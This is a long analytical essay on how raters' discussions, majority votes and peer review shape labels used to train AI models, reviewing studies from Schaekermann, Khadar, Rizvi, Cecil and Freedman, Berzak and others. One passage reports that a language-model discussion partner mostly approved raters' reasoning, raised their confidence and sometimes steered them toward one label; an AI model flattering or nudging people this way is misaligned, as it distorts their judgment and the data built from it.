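Schaekermann and colleagues also report that their procedure discouraged groupthink, which they describe as a tendency to follow the majority blindly, but their evidence is weak. Among 136 discussions that began with two raters against one, they compared the number that ended with everyone accepting the original majority's answer with the number that ended any other way. The two numbers did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), which they took as support for their claim.

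Finding no measurable difference doesn't prove that the two outcomes are equally likely. The bigger problem is that "any other way" combines discussions where the minority persuaded the majority with discussions where the group never agreed.

The published statistic implies a split of 73 to 63, though it doesn't show which number belongs to the majority. If the majority won 63 discussions, the test would give the same result whether the other 73 were 40 minority wins and 33 unresolved cases, or 3 minority wins and 70 unresolved cases. The first breakdown would suggest that raters were open to persuasion. In the second, the majority would have won 63 of the 66 discussions that ended in agreement.

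A better test would count only the discussions that ended in agreement. It would also check separately how often the majority and the minority had been right, since following the majority isn't a fault when the majority has the better argument. The researchers published their full dataset, so others can run this test, although they can check who was right only for the sentences with gold labels.

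The pay may also have encouraged agreement. Raters earned $1 for each stage, and the researchers offered another $0.50 for each disputed case in which the whole group chose the expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". Few cases had an expert answer, so the researchers ended up paying the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two main labels. A lone dissenter therefore had some reason to give in, although nobody could see the others' final answers in time to match them.

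### A language model as the discussion partner

Getting raters to work at the same time is difficult. Schaekermann's raters did about an hour of work, but the four stages began an hour apart, and about a fifth of the raters didn't complete all four. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the other raters with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, which is now several generations old. They told it to behave like Socrates, testing the rater's reasoning with questions without arguing for its own answer.

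Each of 133 participants labelled one sentence and one review from the 2018 study. They sent the model at least two messages about each item, and could then keep the label, change it or choose "not sure". On the sentences with gold labels, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, compared with a rise from 47.2% to only 48.9% in the 2018 data.

This comparison makes human discussion look worse than it was. Khadar and colleagues included labels from 2018 that nobody had discussed because the raters already agreed, while everyone in their own study talked to the model about every item. The 2018 figures are still useful to a company deciding whether to hold discussions, because they show that discussion can greatly improve the disputed labels and still add less than two points to the accuracy of the whole dataset.

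The model's own result is based on 71 labels, of which 38 were right before the chat and 46 afterward. Nobody reconsidered a label without the model, so part of the gain could come from taking a second look.

The improvement also may not reflect better reasoning. The correct answer was "not expressed" for 45 of the 71 labels, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 63.4%, almost the same as the participants' score after the chat. The entire improvement came from changes toward that answer. Participants got nine more of the "not expressed" cases right and one fewer of the "expressed" cases.

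The model sometimes pushed them that way by mistake. It told some participants that a sentence had to state the relationship explicitly, although the rules allowed them to infer it. It told one participant outright that "not expressed" was the more accurate label. Khadar and colleagues say that such errors were rare and that the model more often corrected misunderstandings. But if one model discusses every item with every rater, one misreading of the rules can produce correlated errors throughout the dataset. A human discussion partner who made the same mistake would affect far fewer labels.

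The chats also made people more confident. Across both tasks, the share of labels that participants were "very sure" about rose from 57.5% to 85.3%. The model's most common type of message was approval of their reasoning, which probably contributed to the increase. One participant called it "an echo chamber". A company that uses raters' confidence to decide which labels need checking should record it before a chat like this.

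### Conditions that helped, and the workplace meetings

The human discussions that improved accuracy had several conditions in common. The table compares them with what is known about GlobalLogic's meetings.

| Condition | In the experiments | In the reported meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first labels | All three experiments | Raters submitted labels before meeting, but it is unclear whether the second rater could see the first label |
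| Written reasons | All three, except for the word puzzles in Cicero | Not mentioned |
| Anonymity | Invented names in Schaekermann and colleagues' study; no contact between raters in MicroTalk | Unlikely, since the raters met |
| Private final answers | Hidden from the group in Schaekermann and colleagues' study; given alone in MicroTalk | Not mentioned; one rater reports bullying |
| A way to end without agreeing | "Irresolvable" in Schaekermann and colleagues' study; an exit option in Cicero; keeping one's own label in MicroTalk | Not mentioned |

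None of the experiments removed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't certain which matter. Independent first labels and written reasons have the most direct support. MicroTalk's raters did better when they had to justify their answers, and arguments didn't help raters who read them before choosing.

The case for anonymity and private answers comes mostly from older research on group decisions. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts exchange written estimates and reasons through a facilitator, without meeting or learning who wrote what. Schaekermann and colleagues chose text over voice partly because earlier studies suggested that text reduces the influence of a person's tone. A private final answer also lets a rater stop arguing with a forceful colleague and still record a different view. This matters more if the colleague has authority over the rater, as some reviewers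 do.

When a group can label a case "irresolvable", its members don't have to invent an agreement, and the data keeps readings that a consensus label would erase. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries which found that jurors who had to be unanimous changed their minds more and were more confident in the verdict. They also cite evidence that people under time limits exchange fewer arguments and move toward extremes. GlobalLogic's raters worked to tight deadlines, but it is unknown whether these applied to the meetings.

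A company could adopt most of these conditions without meetings. Two raters who disagree could each write a short reason, read the other's reason and then submit a final label privately. Judging by the gap between MicroTalk and Cicero, this would probably correct fewer labels than a live discussion, but it would take seconds instead of minutes and give raters less opportunity to bully each other.

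If the company prefers meetings, it can check for the problem the GlobalLogic rater described by comparing each rater's labels with the gold labels before and after meetings. Suppose one rater's answer prevails in 18 of 20 meetings, but that rater's first label was right in only 10. If each question has two possible answers, the colleagues who disagreed were right in the other 10 meetings and gave way in at least 8 of them.

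## What a consensus answer leaves out

GlobalLogic's consensus meetings produce labels, which leave little room for qualifications. But raters also write answers for AI models to learn from, as InstructGPT's raters did. If several raters each draft an answer to a contested question and then agree on one version, that version may be more accurate than most of the drafts but still omit something that one draft got right.

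People often call the missing part nuance. The word is vague, but much of what it covers comes down to four things that a reader can look for in a text:

- Stated uncertainty: the writer admits to not knowing something, or says how sure they are.
- Conditions: the answer names a circumstance that would change it.
- Minority readings: the answer includes an interpretation that only some of the raters hold.
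- Grades: the answer falls between yes and no, such as "usually not".

Someone who took no part in the discussion can check an agreed answer by listing these items in each draft and seeing which ones remain in the final text. "It depends on the situation" doesn't count as a condition, because it doesn't specify which situations matter.

A missing item isn't always a loss. If one rater wasn't sure when the Suez Canal opened and a colleague found the date, the agreed answer should leave the doubt out. The checker therefore also needs to note whether anyone resolved the missing point.

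### From three drafts to one answer

The following example is invented. A user asks whether it is cruel to keep a cat indoors, and three raters draft answers.

- Rater 1: "Usually not, as long as the cat has company and places to climb."
- Rater 2: "Probably not, since it keeps the cat away from traffic. But I don't know how to tell a contented cat from a bored one."
- Rater 3: "In one sense, yes. Even a contented cat has lost the freedom to roam."

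The raters then work toward a single answer.

| Step | Text after the step | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| They merge the drafts | "Usually not, as long as the cat has company and places to climb. Staying in keeps it away from traffic. Some people feel that cats should roam." | Rater 2's uncertainty. Rater 3's argument also shrinks to a feeling that "some people" have. |
| They settle the disagreement by two to one | "Usually not, as long as the cat has company and places to climb. Staying in keeps it away from traffic." | The minority reading, that losing freedom can itself be cruel |
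| They shorten the text to give a direct answer | "No. Staying in keeps a cat away from traffic." | The condition and the grade |

Each step looks reasonable, but nobody refuted the points that disappeared. Nobody explained how to spot a bored cat, and the danger of traffic doesn't settle what "cruel" means. The final answer is also wrong, by Rater 1's standard, for an owner who leaves a cat alone all day in a bare room.

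The same raters could have agreed on a better answer: "Usually not, if the cat has company and places to climb, though boredom can be hard to spot. Some people think the loss of freedom is cruel even if the cat is content." This answer keeps all four kinds of nuance in two sentences. A group can agree and still keep the nuance, but can easily lose it if it wants a short verdict.

### Groups that write a text together

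Researchers can measure directly how often this happens only by studying groups that write answers together. No published experiment appears to have tracked raters as they turned separate drafts into a joint one, so the closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of writers.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI models that condense many opinions into one summary. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought their own view was in the minority. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. However, a summary of 1,000 opinions has to omit a great deal, and three raters with three drafts have a much easier task.

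In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) study the treaty system that governs Antarctica, where a proposal passes if no country with a vote blocks it. In their mathematical model, a country that lets a proposal pass may openly support it, mildly favour it without saying so, dislike it but gain nothing by blocking it, or hold back to protect future cooperation. These cases all look the same in a record that shows only that the proposal passed.

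The proposer can also weaken a text until the last objector gives way, so the least willing country sets the limit on what the group can adopt. Raters have no treaty to protect, but a rater who will meet the same colleague tomorrow has a similar reason not to object. The analogy suggests why an agreed answer might be bland, but not how often raters produce one.

### Groups that choose a label

Studies in which groups choose labels can show whether a category remains after discussion, but not whether a qualification remains in a written answer. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, had six raters decide whether social media posts were hostile to autistic people. The raters worked alone for several rounds and discussed disputed posts after each one. Rizvi changed the categories in response to their comments, at first making them finer. By the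 third round, raters could separate ableist language, meaning language prejudiced against disabled people in general, from language aimed at autistic people, and could mark either kind as explicit or implicit.

Before the raters labelled posts as a group, half of them called certain posts ableist but not anti-autistic. As a group, they dropped that answer and labelled the same posts "explicitly anti-autistic". They also felt less confident about calling a post "not ableist" in a group, and chose "unrelated" instead. After the session, they agreed that the simplest option would be a choice between "anti-autistic" and "not anti-autistic", with posts that needed more context counted as "not anti-autistic".

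The group's preferred scheme had no middle grade and no way to state uncertainty. Discussion may not have been the cause, because Rizvi had already simplified the categories in the fourth round. The group session used that simpler scheme, so the raters may no longer have been able to choose the middle category. The sample was also tiny, and one of the six raters belonged to the research team.

The two-way scale produced the highest agreement. Rizvi converted the finer labels to two categories before comparing the scores, so having fewer options doesn't fully explain the result. Practice may have helped, since the raters had already done several rounds. Still, a company that judged its labels by agreement alone would pick the two-way scale and lose the distinction that half the raters had drawn.

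*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) notes that human groups can correct individual errors but can also keep minority views and unresolved disagreement. In Nesta's account, by contrast, people soon all agree on the right answer to a puzzle. The 2026 study used the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle with a known answer. Groups of AI models replaying the human discussions overstated how much consensus there was, so a company shouldn't use simulated raters to estimate how much disagreement would remain among real ones.

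### Counting votes

A majority vote can remove minority readings even if the raters never discuss them. For *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset about ableist language toward autistic people, raters chose between "ableist", "not ableist" and "needs more context". The researchers merged the last two when they calculated agreement, and gave each sentence the most common of its three raters' labels. Of about 2,400 sentences, 242 received the final label "ableist".

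Three raters could have given the 242 sentences classified as ableist at most 726 "ableist" labels, but they gave 1,023 across all the sentences. At least 297 "ableist" labels therefore went to sentences finally classified as not ableist. Some were probably mistakes, but a user who sees only the final label can't tell that any rater disagreed with it.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what vote counting discards when several answers are acceptable. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If training rewards only "1957", it treats the other reading of the question as a mistake.

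The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts based on local online debates. Three participants judged three AI-written responses to each prompt. They could accept as many responses as they liked, and they gave a brief reason for each decision. On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one response that a majority accepted.

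Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, each response would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses, close to the observed 79%. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the prompts had several valid readings or the participants judged leniently.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence of what a consensus answer leaves out. On a prompt about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate norms. Two also accepted an answer about national identity, because it explained the tension between the language's status and how private companies communicate. Choosing only the answer all three accepted would leave out that explanation, even though two of them wanted it.

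In RLHF, a response that narrowly loses the vote can still earn a high reward if the training data record the vote margin. But when raters must choose one of two responses, the data will contain a winner even if every rater thought both were fine.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and argues more broadly that majority voting silences minority views, particularly about toxicity and safety. In one study it cites, altering the mix of raters on a simulated jury changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

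They also argue that pay rules produce some of the agreement. Raters who fear that a client will refuse to pay may hide their own view and guess "what the requester wants". The minority reading is then never recorded, so saving the original labels won't recover it. The review doesn't measure how much agreement arises this way, and the working conditions it describes vary widely. But even careful research can create this incentive, as when Schaekermann and colleagues paid bonuses to groups that agreed.

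### When the disagreement is a mistake

A company that treated every disagreement as a valid reading would preserve many errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked raters and GPT-5 to find factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They then sent 834 sections of the answers, mostly ones on which these judgments conflicted, to two kinds of adjudicator: medical experts, who used their training, and fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence. The adjudicators worked alone, so the study is evidence about individual judgments, not group discussion.

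On average, a single original rater caught only about a fifth of the errors in the final reference labels, though the raters as a group caught more. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments of the disputed sections. A label that misses a dangerous mistake is wrong rather than a minority reading, and keeping it as a second opinion would make the data worse.

But the adjudicators didn't always agree either. Two medical experts gave the same verdict on 92 of 114 sections (81%), and two fact-checkers did so on 137 of 203 (67%). Experts and fact-checkers agreed in 73% of comparisons. Only the expert found an error in 18%, and only the fact-checker did in 9%. The experts may have drawn on clinical experience that published sources don't cover, though they may also have been swayed by the earlier comments, which both groups saw.

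In 12% of their initial judgments, the experts said they needed to do more research. The simplified label records only whether a section contains an error, not whether the expert was unsure. Cecil and Freedman also excluded sections from their reference sets when adjudicators of the same kind disagreed. This makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes some of the hardest cases from the test. They published the individual judgments, so other researchers can put those cases back.

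Raters may also disagree because they use the same word differently. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) tackled this by hiring two groups of four raters for ten weeks. The raters labelled 11,973 online comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. During training, they discussed examples and helped refine the definitions. They then labelled comments individually and met weekly to discuss difficult ones.

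Krippendorff's alpha was 0.248 higher on average than for similar labels from crowdworkers who had no contact with the researchers. For curiosity, it was 0.625, compared with 0.193 for the crowdworkers. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues had also interviewed and trained their raters, so discussion alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that alpha doesn't show whether the labels are good.

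These groups agreed on what the words meant, but each rater still chose their own label for each comment. This is sensible, because people can share a definition of compassion and still disagree about whether a particular comment shows it. But it doesn't remove all pressure to conform. One rater described working toward labels "consistent with the team as a whole", which could mean learning the definitions or giving up their own view. No rater identified as politically centrist or right of centre, so the groups may never have considered some readings of political comments.

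Discussion can also introduce a reading that most of the group had missed. Rizvi's raters first called a clinical description of autistic children's "atypical" reactions implicitly ableist. After learning more about the idea that brains can differ without one kind being normal, they changed the label to explicitly ableist. Munir and colleagues recommend structured discussion to correct for majority voting, because it can bring out context that a vote misses.

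### What raters know but the form doesn't ask

Some nuance is already missing before raters discuss their answers or anyone counts their votes. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers, each working alone, to rate the fairness of a job advert and a beauty advert. The raters highlighted the passages that mattered to them and explained how parts of their social identity, such as gender, class or native language, had shaped their reading. The researchers later interviewed five of them.

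One rater called the job advert "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. An ordinary form would have recorded only the rating. Two other raters reacted in opposite ways to the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" in the beauty advert, and an average score would hide both reactions. One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

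These explanations took time and effort. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes judging two short texts, including the introductory exercises. At £9 an hour, that comes to about £4.80 per person. Some found it upsetting to recall discrimination or awkward to think about their own privilege, and others wrote only a word or two. One left out whether she approved of a passage because she thought it was obvious.

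The study had no comparison group, and the researchers wrote the adverts to raise questions of fairness. It shows that raters can explain a value judgment in useful detail, but it does not show that the explanations improve the labels. Asking for explanations on a sample of contested items would be more practical than asking every time, and raters should be free to decline personal questions.

### How to keep what consensus drops

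The easiest remedy is to save every rater's original label or draft alongside the agreed one, which a before-and-after test requires anyway. Published research often leaves out how raters reached the final label. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers usually reported how researchers recruited raters, but many omitted agreement figures and whether anyone had adjudicated disputes. Only 34.1% of the tasks came with published guidelines. Researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them, but readers can't check what happened to the disagreements.

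Original labels record what raters thought before the group agreed on an answer, so they don't show whether each rater accepted it. Each rater could mark the agreed answer as "I agree", "I can accept this" or "I disagree", and add a sentence of explanation. In the cat example, Rater 3 might write, "The answer covers suffering but ignores the loss of freedom." Raters should do this privately, and their pay shouldn't depend on whether they agree.

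Even incomplete records of this kind are useful. Suppose a company has 200 consensus labels. On 30 of them, at least one rater recorded going along without endorsing the result, and on 90, everyone recorded full support. A formula from van Elteren and Kleshnina shows that the share of labels that somebody merely went along with must be between 15% (30 of 200) and 55% (the 110 without full recorded support). Without any records, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

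An "it depends" option can preserve the conditions on an answer, but the form should ask what the answer depends on. Otherwise raters may use the option to avoid an awkward judgment, as Rizvi's raters seem to have used "unrelated". When raters compare two responses, the form could let them accept both, as Chua and colleagues did. The company also has to keep these answers in the finished dataset. *AUTALIC* collected a "needs more context" label, but its final two-way classification doesn't include it.

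Separate labels for fact and value would show what a disagreement is about. For the cat answer, the company could ask raters whether staying indoors reduces the risk from traffic, and separately whether losing the freedom to roam is cruel. The first question can have a gold label, but the company may want to keep the split in raters' answers to the second. Coyne describes a related approach from a 2022 DeepMind project, in which raters judged whether a response broke specific rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice. Raters answering such a narrow question are less likely to confuse a breach of the rule with their general opinion of the response.

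Specific questions can also expose errors that an overall rating hides. Cecil and Freedman found that "fully accurate" was the most common overall rating for short medical answers whose final labels marked an error in every section.

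## Having raters review each other's work

In peer review, a second rater sees a finished label and approves, corrects or rejects it. The two raters don't have to meet, so a forceful rater has less chance to wear the other down. But the reviewer starts from someone else's answer and often has some power over that person's pay. Whether review removes mistakes or reinforces a bias depends heavily on these two facts and on how the company picks its reviewers.

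Few studies have examined review of preference labels. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people labelled tweets, interview quotes or the grammar of sentences, or copied figures from medical trials.

### Two documented processes

For a 2023 project that trained an AI model to be both helpful and harmless, researchers worked with an outside labelling firm, which tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. When a rater finished a batch, the firm's quality team reviewed it. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The researchers didn't demand 100% agreement, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have imposed their own biases on the labels.

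The researchers check a sample of each batch to decide whether to accept it, but accepting a batch doesn't correct the labels outside the sample. The check is also imprecise. If the researchers would agree with 85% of the labels in a batch of 500, a random sample of 50 will still reach the 90% threshold about one time in five.

The project's raters agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of harmlessness comparisons, yet the researchers approved at least 90% of the labels they inspected. The firm's own review may explain some of the gap. But a reviewer can approve any label that seems defensible, and in a close comparison either choice may seem so. A 90% approval rate is therefore much weaker evidence of quality than 90% agreement between independent labels.

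When raters had to give one overall preference instead of judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, their agreement fell to 61.65% and the approval rate dropped below 80%. Some seemingly careless labelling may therefore come from asking raters to judge too much at once.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower kind of review used at IBM. Raters wrote test conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and corrected its answers as they went. A reviewer then read the conversation, repaired answers, changed which documents counted as relevant and left comments on particular turns. In-house raters took 60 to 75 minutes on average to create a conversation and 30 to 45 minutes to review one. This kind of review can improve the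 conversation and teach the rater, but it takes at least half as long as creating the conversation.

### The pull of a label already on the screen

A reviewer who reads the first label before forming a view may judge the item differently from someone who hasn't seen that label. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with labels suggested by a language model. They hired 410 raters to label quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main test used 200 New York quotes about health and COVID-19, and 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines.

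Some raters saw only the quote. Others also saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. Five raters labelled each quote under each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

When raters saw no suggestions, their majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When the form already highlighted GPT-4's labels, the share was 81% to 87%, and naming AI as the source made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that raters chose unanimously also rose, from 8% to 38%.

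GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Raters spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but their results on simple comprehension checks were not measurably different.

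Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the raters' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Its output was the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the raters' labels. Unaided raters gave 4 quotes the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data, while raters who had seen the suggestions gave it to 19. A health department could have drawn quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

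The experiment can't show which set was better, because the themes are open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have noticed some that the unaided raters missed. But a company can't use raters who have just read a model's answers to judge how well that model labels.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect among highly trained reviewers. The task was to link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and name the relationship. Five MIT students with months of practice worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch, another reviewed it, and two more each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. Nobody told the reviewers whether a person or a program had produced each analysis. They had to mark every word as approved or corrected,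 so that they wouldn't approve anything by oversight.

The two parsers got 82.3% and 82.1% of words fully correct when scored against the version that one student had written and another had reviewed. When each was scored against a reviewed version of its own output, the figures rose to 89.2% and 87.9%. The remaining student then compared the versions without knowing their source, and preferred the human-based one in 57% to 64% of disagreements.

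These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of errors the reviewers caught. If the human-based version was right, the first parser got 17.7% of words wrong, but its reviewers changed only 10.8%, so they corrected at most 61% of its errors. For the second parser, the limit is 68%. These reviewers had a detailed rulebook and, as far as the experiment describes, no strict deadline, so reviewers of rushed preference labels may well catch fewer errors.

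The reviewer of the human-based version was also anchored, because they too had started from someone else's analysis. That version was better mainly because its first draft was better. Reviewed work tends to keep some of the strengths and weaknesses of the first draft.

Seeing a suggested label can help raters. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had students label tweets as supporting government measures, opposing them, commenting neutrally or being unrelated. On 60 tweets with gold labels from experts, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students who saw suggestions from a fixed model. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with them.

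But the model had trained on the same pool of expert-labelled tweets that those 60 came from, and its suggestions matched the gold labels on 97% of them. On tweets held out of its training, the model was right only 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided students. The 91% therefore shows how much people gain from a first label that is almost always right. It is weak evidence of how much suggestions would help on new tweets, where copying the model would probably have been no better than working alone.

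Beck and colleagues found no sign that the students grew more trusting with practice. The students accepted 73% of the fixed model's suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. One student in another group accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second on each on average, and the researchers threw out that student's labels. A company that judged reviewers only by how often they agreed with first raters would rank such a reviewer very highly.

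Reviewers who make many changes may still be anchored to the work they are reviewing. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), raters worked on videos that software had already divided into segments. They accepted 24% of the segments unchanged and moved the boundaries of 65%, but they might have divided the videos quite differently if they had started from scratch.

The review form can also discourage corrections. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check emissions tables that AI had filled in. Those who had to supply a correction for every error they reported made fewer corrections and missed more errors, although they also changed fewer correct entries. On many forms, approving a label takes one click, while rejecting it takes several minutes of writing. A company could let reviewers quickly flag a doubtful label and pay someone else to work out the right answer.

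### From a machine's suggestion to a colleague's label

Anchoring doesn't seem to depend on knowing that a machine made the suggestion. Naming AI as the source changed little in the experiment with community quotes, and the grammar reviewers didn't know the source. A colleague's label would probably influence reviewers too.

In the grammar study, reviewers left 94.8% of the words in a fellow student's analysis unchanged, while two students who analysed sentences from scratch agreed on only 88.3%. Some of the extra agreement is useful, since a reviewer who sees a correct analysis avoids slips of their own. The gap doesn't measure anchoring, because the first figure comes from essays and the second from newspaper articles.

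Colleagues' labels should usually bias a whole dataset less than GPT-4's suggestions did. GPT-4 suggested labels for every quote, so it pulled all the raters toward one reading and produced correlated errors. With 50 first raters, reviewers would be pulled in many directions, and one rater's odd habits would affect only the items that rater labeled. This protection disappears if the first raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

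A reviewer's relationship with the first rater can also affect the review. Reviewers may defer to a senior rater, go easy on a friend or look for faults because that is their job. Experiments with machine suggestions can't measure how strong these effects are. They support the expectation that a visible first label will sway the reviewer, but the jump from 40% to more than 80% isn't a reliable estimate of the effect in peer review.

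### Working for approval

A reviewer can influence a label before seeing it if the rater knows what the reviewer likes. At IBM, in-house raters earned an hourly wage, while outside raters earned money for each accepted conversation and might have to redo a rejected one without extra pay. An outside rater who disagrees with the reviewer has to weigh giving an honest judgment against the risk of unpaid work.

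Peer review gives raters a good incentive when the reviewer knows the right answer. A rater who expects someone to check the opening date of the Suez Canal will probably look it up. But suppose two responses are equally accurate, the rater prefers the shorter one, and the reviewer always prefers the longer one. After a few rejections, the rater starts choosing the longer one. The rater's approval rate rises and the rater seems to have learned the task, but the label now reflects the reviewer's taste. Munir and colleagues' review, discussed earlier, describes the same kind of guessing about what a client wants.

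Fieldwork inside labelling companies suggests this influence is often routine. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They found that the interests and priorities of people above the raters strongly shaped how raters interpreted the images, and that people at the companies largely took this for granted. A rater may therefore follow a manager's or client's interpretation without feeling any pressure. The fieldwork is good evidence about who gets to define a label, but the researchers didn't compare the results with gold labels, so it can't show how often the people in charge were wrong.

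Raters also learn less from a rejection if nobody explains it. IBM's researchers could message their in-house raters directly, but they sent feedback to the outside raters in batches through a representative of the labelling firm. All seven in-house raters later described the steps of the task in the right order. Three of the ten outside raters who reported creating more than 100 conversations still got the order wrong. The groups differed in other ways too, but those three hadn't learned the procedure from practice alone.

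### Promoting the people who agree

An obvious way to choose reviewers is to test how closely they agree with existing reviewers or gold labels. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters partly on that basis. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how Menick and colleagues used a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts.

Repeatedly dropping the raters who disagree most with the majority can leave only raters who share its preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the longer of two otherwise equally good responses, and 40 prefer the shorter. The company uses the majority's choices as gold labels, tests everyone against them and drops the 25 lowest scorers, all of whom prefer shorter responses. Now 60 of the remaining 75 raters, or 80%, prefer longer responses. If the company drops the other 15 in the next round, all the remaining raters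 will prefer longer responses.

The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree has risen from about 52% to 68% and then to 100%, although no rater has changed their mind. A manager who tracked agreement would think the training programme was working very well. If the new reviewers come from this group and write the next gold labels, later tests will be based on the same preference.

Facts are less vulnerable to this process, provided the gold labels are right. If 10 of 100 gold labels are wrong, a rater who answers every question correctly scores 90%, while one who makes the same mistakes as the test's writers scores 100%. The better rater would only just have passed the 2023 safety project's entry test.

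Whether this selection is a fault also depends on the rater's role. Under what Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment, so it makes sense to choose people who agree with the designers. Selecting this way does much more harm when the company wants to learn what a wider community thinks, because the test removes the people who could have told the company something new.

### Where review corrects errors

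The best evidence for peer review also comes from the grammar students. In a second experiment, with 300 sentences from newspaper articles, two students analysed each sentence from scratch. Two others then reviewed one analysis each, without seeing the other. Agreement between the two versions rose from 88.3% to 90.3%.

The simplest explanation for this rise in agreement is that the reviewers corrected careless mistakes. The students had trained together, so some of the rise may also reflect shared conventions. A shared starting point can't explain it, because each reviewer began with a different analysis. The gain was modest, since about five-sixths of the original disagreement remained.

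IBM's in-house reviewers also found problems that an earlier check had missed. The outside firm's quality team first rejected 309 of 800 conversations. The in-house reviewers then checked a sample of the rest and accepted only 69% of it, compared with 87% of the conversations from their own group. They may have been more lenient with their colleagues, but the in-house conversations were also longer and drew on a wider range of documents.

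Review changed the conversations as well as filtering them. Outside conversations averaged 2.9 corrected answers before review, and those the reviewers accepted averaged 3.4. This increase overstates how many corrections review added if reviewers mainly rejected conversations with few corrections. Reviewers were told to look for challenging conversations, which encouraged such rejections because a chatbot's answers to easy questions need little correction. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not controlled. The two groups had different pay, experience and access to the researchers, so the 18-point gap in acceptance can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

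Medical researchers have directly compared reviewing a colleague's work with doing it again. When researchers combine the results of many trials, someone has to extract the data from each published article. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a study by Buscemi and colleagues that tested two ways of doing this on 30 trials. In one, two people extracted the data independently. In the other, one person extracted the data and a second verified it.

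The independent pair made fewer errors, with a reported difference of 21.7% in the total error rate, but took 49 minutes longer on average. One person had extracted the reference answers and an experienced statistician had verified them. Because the verification method used the same procedure, any bias should have been in its favour, yet independent extraction still did better. The errors barely changed the combined estimates of treatment effects, but mistakes in a dataset of separate labels are not guaranteed to be as harmless.

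### Expert reviewers and a difficult exam

Choosing reviewers with advanced degrees doesn't solve the problem if they have too little time or are checking for the wrong thing. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions for testing AI models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes how the organisers built it.

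Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a detailed explanation. The organisers first tried the question on several leading AI models and kept it only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions passed. People with graduate degrees in the relevant field then reviewed each one one to three times, mainly to help contributors improve it. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved questions for the exam.

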